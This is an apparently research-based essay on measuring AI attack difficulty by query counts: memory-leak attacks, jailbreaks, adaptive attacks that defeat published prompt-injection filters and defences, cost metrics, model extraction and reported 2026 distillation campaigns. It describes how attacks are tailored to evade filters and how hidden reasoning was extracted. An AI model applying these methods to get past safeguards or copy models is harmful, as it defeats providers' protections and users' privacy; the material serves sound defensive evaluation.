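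The two quantities differ widely in *SPORE*, where Cui and colleagues tested an attack that recovers private details, such as social security and phone numbers, from an AI assistant's memory. They used 1.5 bits per query as a reference value for a high leak. This figure describes how quickly the failure rate falls as the attacker repeats the attack, not how much private information a reply contains. A random nine-digit number has about 30 bits of uncertainty, so a reply that narrows it to 20 candidates reveals more than 25 bits.

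The estimates can also mislead anyone designing a defence by making a system look safer than it is. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network to relate what the attacker saw to the outcome, using methods that tend to underestimate mutual information, *I*. They call this conservative, but the minimum number of queries is a fixed amount divided by *I*, so underestimating *I* makes the minimum too high.

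### What hiding probabilities and reasoning achieves

The query counts are the best evidence that hiding output helps. These attackers appear to need ten or more times as many queries when a service withholds token probabilities and reasoning. The exact factor is uncertain. Kaneko and Baldwin say in their results section that revealing both reduces the number of queries roughly tenfold, but in their conclusion they say it does so by ten to a hundred times.

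Seeing the model's reasoning may explain only part of why reasoning helps the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning separately from its answer, but the researchers had to ask GPT-4o-mini and the OLMo 2 models to think step by step. Asking for this can change the answer as well as add text to it, so some of those models may have become easier to attack because they were reasoning, and hiding the text would not fully undo that.

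Services can also make replies less varied by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, the estimated information in each reply fell and attacks needed more queries. MBZUAI notes that a lower temperature can make the output repetitive and dull.

Neither measure did much against the newer attack. Cui and colleagues tested it on 560 cases, with and without token probabilities, and allowed up to five attempts per case.

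| Model | Token probabilities | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hidden | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | Visible | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Hidden | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Visible | 45% | 69% |

When the probabilities were hidden, the attacker could try up to 20 candidate answers and needed 5.45 tries on average. When they were visible, the attacker had to settle on a single answer. Because of this difference, the results do not show that revealing probabilities protects the smaller model. Hiding them made the attacker use a few extra guesses and prevented very few thefts. Temperature made little difference. Cui and colleagues suggest filtering the output instead, which makes sense when one reply can contain nearly the whole secret.

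### Whether a jailbreak has a secret to find

An attacker who wants a chip's key or a hidden system message must learn one fixed secret, while a jailbreak attacker can use any prompt that produces a harmful answer.

Suppose there are a million possible prompts and a thousand of them, scattered at random, get past a filter. A complete list of the ones that work would contain about 11,400 bits of information. An attacker who tries prompts at random will find one after about a thousand tries on average, though a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try without having learned anything. Each try reveals about 0.011 bits, so a thousand tries reveal roughly 11 bits, a thousandth of the information in the complete list.

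Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem does not separate these two goals. They define the minimum number of queries by whether the attack has failed, but their proof is about whether the attacker has wrongly identified a hidden property *T*. The proof needs *T* to exist before the first query and to influence every reply, but for a jailbreak, *T* is whether the reply counts as a success, which the attacker works out from the reply itself. If the judge looks only at the answer text, the text already determines *T*, and token probabilities can't add any information about it. The increase that Kaneko and Baldwin measured for jailbreaks may therefore partly reflect how much information their neural network could extract from each kind of output.

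The theory also poorly describes attackers who learn nothing from the replies. Kaneko and Baldwin write that such an attacker needs roughly 1/*e* queries, so cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent would take ten times as many. But if a jailbreak works on 1 percent of independent tries, the attacker needs 230 tries to cut the chance of failure to 10 percent and 459 to cut it to 1 percent, only twice as many. For a fixed key, no number of uninformative queries is enough.

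Fano's inequality can be adapted to goals with many acceptable answers. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends it to guesses that only have to be close to the right value. In the example with a million prompts, similar reasoning replaces the number of possible answers with the ratio of all prompts to working ones, which is 1,000. The attacker then needs about 10 bits instead of 20 to find a prompt that works, and the bound for 90 percent success is about 700 tries. Guessing at random takes about 2,300, so the bound is valid but rather loose.

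Nobody knows how many prompts get past a real filter or how much those prompts resemble one another. If working prompts are similar, an attacker can use a near miss to decide what to try next. Token probabilities may help the attacker because they can show that a refused prompt came closer to working than the one before. The measured drop from a thousand queries to a hundred is consistent with a better-guided search, but it doesn't establish the minimum number of queries other attackers would need.

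Mutual information fits better when the attacker wants a forbidden fact and can piece it together from several replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) studies attackers who split a forbidden question into smaller ones and combine the answers. It proposes a safety condition that limits the expected amount of forbidden information in the replies, though this makes them somewhat less useful. Such a limit could catch harm spread over several replies.

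## Why tests with fixed attacks overstate a defence

Nobody can yet calculate the fewest queries a jailbreak needs, so testers have to estimate a defence's strength by attacking it. Many run a fixed set of known attacks, which takes little effort and lets them compare defences on identical inputs. But real attackers can use other attacks, and a defence that does well against the fixed set can do very badly against those.

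### The argument

The case against relying on fixed attacks has four steps:

1. A defence is only as strong as the lowest query count among all the attacks its attackers could feasibly carry out, because they choose which one to use.
2. The count for any single attack is equal to that minimum or higher.
3. An attack chosen without regard to the defence seldom comes close to the minimum.
4. A count from such an attack therefore usually makes the defence look stronger than it is.

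In symbols, if *A* is the set of feasible attacks and *T*(*a*) is the count for attack *a*, the defence's strength is

*T*\* = min<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *T*(*a*).

The same argument applies to attack success rates, except that the attacker looks for the highest one. *SoK* (2026) gives an example from tests on an AI agent, a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. A defence called ICD cut the success rates of three attacks to zero, but a fourth attack succeeded 46 percent of the time and a fifth 66 percent. A tester who ran only the first three would have reported that ICD blocked every attempt.

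The second step follows from the definition of a minimum for true counts, but it may not hold for measured ones. A judge's false alarms can push a measured count below the true minimum, and an attack that learns from its score may learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues saw this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where one automated attacker raised its score without showing anything about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

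The first step depends on which attacks count as feasible, and people disagree about that. The third step is a claim about how defences behave in practice, so it needs evidence.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

The earliest evidence comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers proposed many defences, and the standard attacks often failed against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences had only hidden the signal that standard attacks follow to find a classifier's mistakes, and attacks designed for those defences could still find them.

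Defenders then began to run adaptive tests themselves, but this didn't solve the problem. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose creators had already used adaptive attacks. Some creators also used the term loosely. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the creators of a defence called Sabre ran several fixed attacks, reported the worst result and called the test adaptive. Taking the worst of several results is better than using one, but it still gives only an upper limit on the minimum number of queries an attacker needs.

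Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of these defences, showed how fragile they could be in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier from a leading security conference labelled 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. Carlini changed one character in the attack code its creators had used to test it, and its accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent. Carlini expects language models to be harder to test. It takes about two days to tell whether an image defence works, but Carlini doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model.

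### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried this approach on twelve published defences for language models. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time. They published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

They considered three levels of access. An attacker with full access can read the model's parameters and calculate how changes to the input would affect the output. One with less access sees the model's replies and the probabilities or scores behind them, and one with the least sees only the replies. At every level, the attacker may know the defence's design and has plenty of computing power.

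The attacks came from four families. Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to the input look promising. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error. Search attacks keep the best attempts so far and have a language model produce variations of them. In the fourth family, people try whatever they can think of. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence.

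| Type of defence | How it works | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%; MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more; PIGuard 71% |
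| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON 95%; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences with different benchmarks and models. In the tests of filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal.

More detailed results cover prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The researchers compared the benchmark's own fixed attack with a search attack of up to 800 queries. The table shows results for two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table omits that column.

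| Defence | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: search attack | Gemini: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
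| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

On Gemini, the fixed attack was misleading about some defences and reasonably informative about others. PIGuard and MELON looked perfect under the fixed attack, but the search attack beat them in most cases. Against Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent with no defence, which suggested that Spotlighting did very little.

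The zeros on GPT-5 Mini are no evidence for or against the defences, because the fixed attack also failed without them. Ma and colleagues found the same with Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time on the undefended model, so any defence added to it would appear to work. A tester can catch this by first running the attack without the defence.

The median query counts are the closest figures here to traces-to-disclosure. On Gemini, Spotlighting raised the median from 13 to 14, and PIGuard raised it to 46. The protected chip of 2005 needed at least 180 times as many traces as the unprotected one. But these medians, like that chip's mean, leave out the failures. Against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47 percent of cases. The published median for those successes is 73.5 queries, but the median over all cases, including failures, is above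 the 800-query budget.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences gave no more protection than no defence. That fits the results for Gemini, but Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. They expect that a bigger budget would produce high success rates there too. They may be right, since the search varied a lot from run to run and they ran it only once per case, but the measured results don't yet establish this.

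### The contest

The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote text for the agent to read and watched what it did. Every challenge had at least one winner.

The researchers compared the contest with the search attack on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that were used in both. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each challenge and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two.

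The contest tested the entrants' persistence and imagination, with feedback after each attempt. Nobody told them that there might be a defence, so the contest didn't test knowledge of its design. The researchers recommend that companies give their human testers full details of any defence, which would probably make the attacks stronger.

Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini without a defence, and 0.4 percent succeeded when MELON protected it. If each submission had the same independent chance of success, MELON would have raised the average number of tries needed for a success from 9 to 250. In a challenge with another version of Gemini, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (44 percent) than without it (29 percent). These figures are rough because the submissions came from people of very different abilities.

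### Eight agent defences

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on one built on Llama 3 8B. Their attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and they tailored an attack to each defence. Every attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases.

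A filter trained to detect injections flagged 61 percent of the original attacks on each agent. After the researchers adapted the attacks to avoid it, the filter flagged 1 percent on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent on the Llama agent. The filter had learned what the earlier attacks looked like, so it missed most of the attacks that looked different.

But fitting the attack to the defence doesn't explain the whole increase. With no defence, the original attacks succeeded on the Llama agent only 9 percent of the time. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time even with a defence in place, so they must also have been much better at manipulating the agent itself. Both models were also small, and few outsiders have full access to a commercial model.

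### Learning from replies and knowing the design

The attackers in these studies could learn from replies and make many attempts, and they often knew the defence's design, all of which gave them an advantage over a fixed attack. It matters which of these advantages made the attacks succeed, because a company can keep its design secret but has to reply to its users.

Nasr and colleagues ran their search against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time even though they had not told the attacking model about the defence. When the attacking model knew exactly how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95 percent, eliminating about four fifths of the remaining failures.

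Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with much less information. It did not know which defence the agent used, and it learned only how often each injected text succeeded. A language model had six rounds to improve the text, using general knowledge of the kinds of defences that exist. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to 28 percent against PIGuard, from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 percent against Protect AI. Tests with fixed attacks had therefore overstated how well these filters work, even against an attacker who knew almost nothing about them.

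In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what an attacker gains from further rounds. They had three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an assistant to reveal another user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered earlier replies, but the defending model started afresh each time.

| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
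|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The table shows revised figures from Jain and colleagues, whose abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gave a success rate of 8.3 to 19.0 percent for 15 rounds. The rate was still rising at round 15, so the 15-round result isn't the attacker's best either.

These increases alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per round would succeed 14 percent of the time within 15 independent rounds, which is close to the result for Gemini. For the other two models, 315 first rounds without a success are consistent with a success rate of nearly 1 percent per round.

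A separate experiment in three of the scenarios compared attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers who made the same number of attempts without that history. Those with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, and those without it succeeded in none. Even if two disputed successes are left out, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67 percent of trials but on a different model in only 12 percent. This helps explain why fixed attacks, which testers usually collect from older systems, are often weak. Defenders have also had time to train on them. Nasr and colleagues point out that many creators build known attacks into their defences and hope the protection will extend to new ones.

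### Defences that held

Tests with fixed attacks overstate some defences only a little, if at all. The defences that did best in Ma and colleagues' tests limit what the agent can do, whatever text it reads. Progent uses the user's request to decide which tools the agent may use. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted text from controlling important actions. If the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, the agent has no permission to make a payment, so rewording a malicious review doesn't help the attacker.

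CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points, while the filters PIGuard and Protect AI cut it by a quarter to a half.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their study because the attacks could not succeed in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They note that such defences suit only some tasks. Their result is therefore strong evidence about prompting, training, filtering and secret checks, but it doesn't show that every kind of defence will fail.

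*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar exception. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before sending it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works when the programmer knows which secret to look for. It can't recognise dangerous advice in general, so the result is of limited use to people defending against jailbreaks.

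An adaptive attack can also be weaker than a fixed one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fixed attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks 2.6 percent. The experiment was preliminary, with only three repetitions. If the figures are right, the fixed attack gives the better estimate of the defence's weakness, because an attacker would choose the attack that succeeds more often.

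The same caution applies to new defences, even when adaptive attacks rarely succeed against them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. This is much better evidence than a fixed test, but an attack they didn't try might succeed more often.

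The same study compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven older defences. With adaptive attacks, the highest success rate against each defence rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points. However, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

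### Whether a defence holds, or what it costs to break

Researchers who accept that fixed attacks mislead still disagree about what a better test should measure. Nasr and colleagues write that they aim to find out whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, if breaking them would take more computing power than current technology can deliver. But they don't think a defence deserves the same credit if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) can break it in a day.

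Ehghaghi and colleagues, who proposed the compute to 50 percent risk, take the opposite view. They argue that real attackers have limited budgets and attack only if the result is worth the expense, so a defender should try to make attacks too expensive for them and doesn't need perfect robustness. They cite the twelve broken defences as an example of incomplete cost accounting, in which researchers treat all queries as equally expensive.

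That explanation fits some of the twelve better than others. Spotlighting added only one query to the median on Gemini, so it would look weak by any measure. The contest suggests that MELON, however, may have made success much rarer for ordinary attackers. MELON fails if the only test is whether an attacker can break it, but it might still be worth having for the effort it adds.

*TRACE* (2026) measures a defence with a ratio of attacker effort, much like the comparison of protected and unprotected chips. It divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort per success, then divides the result with the defence by the result without it. Suppose an attack on an undefended model takes an average of 10 turns of conversation per request and succeeds on 50% of requests, so each success takes 20 turns on average. If a defence raises the effort to 15 turns per request and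 cuts the success rate to 25%, each success takes 60 turns and the ratio is 3.

The ratio depends heavily on the attack. For a version of LlamaGuard on a small Llama model, it was 4.8 against one attack but 1.0 against two others, so an attacker who already preferred one of those two would need no more queries with the guard than without it. Averaging the ratios would hide this, so a tester needs the lowest query count across attacks with the defence and the lowest without it.

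The cost of breaking a defence also depends on the attacker's skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates this cost in dollars for two kinds of attacker. The first tries each candidate jailbreak on a few requests and quickly drops the failures, while the second pays for a full test of every candidate. A company that assumes the second kind but faces the first will overestimate how much attackers must spend to break its defence.

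Tests with fixed attacks can also overstate the effort needed to break a defence, because that effort is the minimum over all feasible attacks. Chip evaluators address this by counting the traces that a worst-case attacker needs. An AI developer could likewise report the queries and computation used by the strongest adaptive attack it could find.

The strongest argument for Nasr and colleagues' position is that an attacker may have to pay for the search only once. Suppose a day on a GPU cluster costs $1,000 and produces a prompt that works on every request. If the attacker uses it a thousand times, each use costs a dollar, and anyone who gets a copy pays almost nothing. The cost matters much more if the attacker has to repeat the search for every request. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that attacks on the same model can often, but not always, be reused. A useful cost estimate would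 therefore separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of reusing it.

### Attackers weaker than the worst case

Some researchers object that attackers like those in worst-case tests barely exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most work on image defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They wanted researchers to state what plausible attackers can do and why they would do it.

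There is some evidence for this objection in computer security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that real attackers have used gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders can't see the parameters of such a system and usually can't query it. A defence designed to stop gradient-based attacks might therefore take a lot of resources and protect against very little.

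One reply is that attackers can get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes and keep the best ones, which follows the same strategy less efficiently. The objection also applies little to Nasr and colleagues, who used a gradient-based attack on only one of the twelve defences, where reinforcement learning did slightly better. Their search attack worked with text, and the people in the contest used a web page.

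The objection is more convincing when it concerns effort. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably won't run 800 carefully chosen queries, and many will copy a prompt they found online. A fixed set of known prompts is a reasonable way to test a defence against those people. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers, as part of a wider defence.

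But once a skilled attacker publishes a prompt that works, less skilled attackers can copy it, and a test based on last year's collection no longer represents the attacks they use. Automated attacks also reduce the skill needed. Ma and colleagues assume only that the attacker can post text where an agent will read it and pay to use a leading language model.

Carlini gives another reason to test the worst case, and it applies even if nobody is attacking the model. If a determined adversary can't make a model do something harmful, the model is unlikely to do it by accident. A test against weak attackers doesn't give the same assurance.

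Developers who can't run a strong adaptive test can still limit their claims to what they measured. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves those failed runs out of its results, states that a failed run is no evidence of robustness, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

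## Counting the queries needed to copy a model

Model extraction is the attack on AI systems that most closely resembles key recovery. The secret is a fixed set of parameters, and the attacker can test a copy by comparing its replies with the original's on new inputs, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful.

Unlike a key, which decrypts nothing if a few bits are wrong, a copy of a model may be almost as useful as the original even if it is slightly wrong. A tester therefore has to decide how good the copy must be before counting the queries.

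### What counts as a copy

An attacker might want any of four things:

- **The exact parameters.** Two networks compute the same results if some of their neurons merely swap places, so researchers accept any equivalent set.
- **One component**, such as a single layer.
- **A copy that agrees with the original** on nearly all inputs, whatever its parameters are.
- **A student that performs as well on a task**, even if it words its answers differently or makes different mistakes.

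How often a copy agrees with the original model depends on the inputs used to compare them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses two measures of disagreement. Test error is the share of inputs resembling the training data on which the two models disagree, and uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. A copy of a spam filter might agree with the original on every ordinary email and disagree on strange ones. That would satisfy someone who wants to avoid paying for the service, but perhaps not a spammer looking for messages that the filter misses. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found that 10,000 random inputs gave stable estimates, though a copy that matches on all 10,000 could still disagree on up to about 0.03 percent of inputs.

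For near-exact copies, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses a stricter standard called (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. The copy's output must be within ε of the original's on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The paper reports results for δ = 10<sup>−9</sup>, which allows one exception in a billion, and for δ = 0, which allows none.

For a student, the count is the number of replies it has to train on before its accuracy reaches a chosen level *a*:

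*N*(*a*) = min { *n* : accuracy after *n* replies ≥ *a* }.

The number of queries needed depends on the student model as well as the model it copies. A student that already scores 70 percent needs fewer queries to reach 75 percent than one that starts at 20 percent.

### Published counts

In 2016, Amazon, BigML and other companies let customers train models online and query them for a fee. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then copied them by querying them. Copying two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two BigML models took 1,150 and 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The slowest copy took 35 minutes, and at BigML's prices its queries would have cost between about 40 cents and $20.

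The counts were low because the replies were detailed. The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which in the simplest case have *d* + 1 parameters for *d* input features. The service returned a precise confidence value with each answer, and each value gives one equation in the unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 queries are enough. The queries can be random, like the messages in the smart-card attack, because none has to depend on an earlier reply. The BigML models were decision trees, and to extract them the attacker did have to choose queries based on earlier replies.

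Later researchers treated neural networks as if they were ciphers. The 2020 paper recovered small networks with orders of magnitude fewer queries per parameter than earlier work, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and demonstrated its attack on an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters. The number of queries was already manageable, so a query count alone would not show this advance.

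An attack needs far more queries when the model returns only a label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports about 10.5 million queries for a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons. With 14 percent more queries, the largest error in any parameter fell by a factor of about 160. Specifying the network's roughly 8,200 parameters at this higher precision takes about 145,000 bits. Each label provides at most one bit, so the more precise attack used about 80 times the information-theoretic minimum number of queries.

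The network was tiny because the computation grows roughly as *n* × 2<sup>*n*²+*n*+*k*</sup> for *n* neurons in *k* layers. Four neurons in one layer take about 8 million steps, and ten would take more than 10<sup>34</sup>. Researchers have since found a polynomial-time attack for label-only replies. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites that attack and addresses image networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

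None of these attacks recovers all the parameters of a large language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the layer that converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. This cost less than $20 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the layer's width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. The result matters because the attack extracted exact information from a commercial model, but the layer can't be used to answer questions without the rest of the model.

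Copying behaviour can also be cheap if the model does only one job. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes student models trained to copy two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. The queries cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Cohere's was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a variant of BERT, the public model that the student also started from. The paper recommends that companies start from a model attackers can't guess, but the defence would then depend partly on keeping the design secret.

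| Goal | Target | Reported count or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on every tested input | Four Amazon and BigML models | 650 to 4,013 queries |
| Near-exact parameters, from labels alone | Network with four hidden neurons | 10.5 to 11.9 million queries |
| One layer | OpenAI's ada and babbage | Under $20 |
| One layer | OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | Under $2,000 (estimate) |
| Similar behaviour | Two commercial embedding models | About $68 and $88 |

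The attack on the four-neuron network took thousands of times more queries than the attack on Amazon's service, mostly because the attackers had different goals and the replies revealed different amounts. The query counts alone therefore don't show how the two systems compare in security.

### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

A company that wants a better chatbot can train its own model on a rival's replies, so it has little need for the rival's exact parameters. In 2026, several American developers accused others of training models this way on a huge scale.

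In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns.

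| Company accused | Published | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February | | over 3.4 million | part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February | | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
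| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI had first observed the attempt in early July.

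Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, using evidence such as network addresses and account records. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US government broadly supports Anthropic's account. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory that names every company in the table except Xiaomi, adds StepFun, and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

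### Why these volumes are not minimum counts

Anthropic observed 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, but nobody has shown that copying Claude's abilities takes that many. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A company with cheap access has little reason to stop at the minimum, since extra data may still improve its model.

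Some of the traffic wasn't used to collect training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges, so part of that traffic served customers whether or not anyone trained on it. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already extracted.

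The true volume could also be higher than reported. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the figures cover only campaigns that companies detected and disclosed. An attacker may also not need to send the queries itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, which would put SenseTime's own query count for that data at zero.

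Exchanges also vary in length. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. At Lambert's estimated lengths, collecting that many tokens would take about 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges. This is only a rough guide, because R1's developers weren't trying to use as few examples as possible either.

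The biggest gap in the reports is that they don't include how good the copies became, or after how many exchanges. This is like reporting that someone recorded 1.5 million traces from a chip without reporting whether they recovered the key. CNAS explains that directly measuring the benefit of the copied data would mean training the same model twice, with and without that data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The accused companies also hold much of the data needed for the comparison.

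CNAS argues that such competitive firms would be making a remarkable error if copying weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to believe the data helped them, but it doesn't show how little data would have been enough.

### Limits on queries and detail

Developers can make copying harder by limiting queries, returning less detail, detecting suspicious use or altering the replies. A limit on queries per account works well only if the attacker needs many queries or has few accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million queries a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the same accounts would have taken about 14 months to send 151 million. But an attacker who needed only 5,231 queries, as in one small distillation experiment, could send them in a day from 53 accounts under the same limit.

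In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested reduced output detail as a defence by designing attacks for a service that returned only labels, without confidence values. For some kinds of model, these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of inputs. Because the attacks were adapted to the defence, the factor of 100 is more informative than a finding that the old attack stopped working. However, the query counts are not for identical goals, because the best earlier copies had matched the original on every input tested.

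Language model developers now often hide token probabilities and replace the model's reasoning with a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from summaries written by commercial models.

Attackers have also looked for ways to recover the full reasoning. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. It needed the test requests to find a way past the defence, but did not have to repeat them afterwards.

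### Altered replies

Some newer defences change the wording of replies so that they remain useful to readers but make poor training data. *Antidistillation sampling*, one of the best known, uses a small stand-in student model to estimate which words would harm a copy's learning, and makes the original model more likely to choose them. In its original test, it cut the copy's accuracy by about 40 percent and the original model's by about 20 percent.

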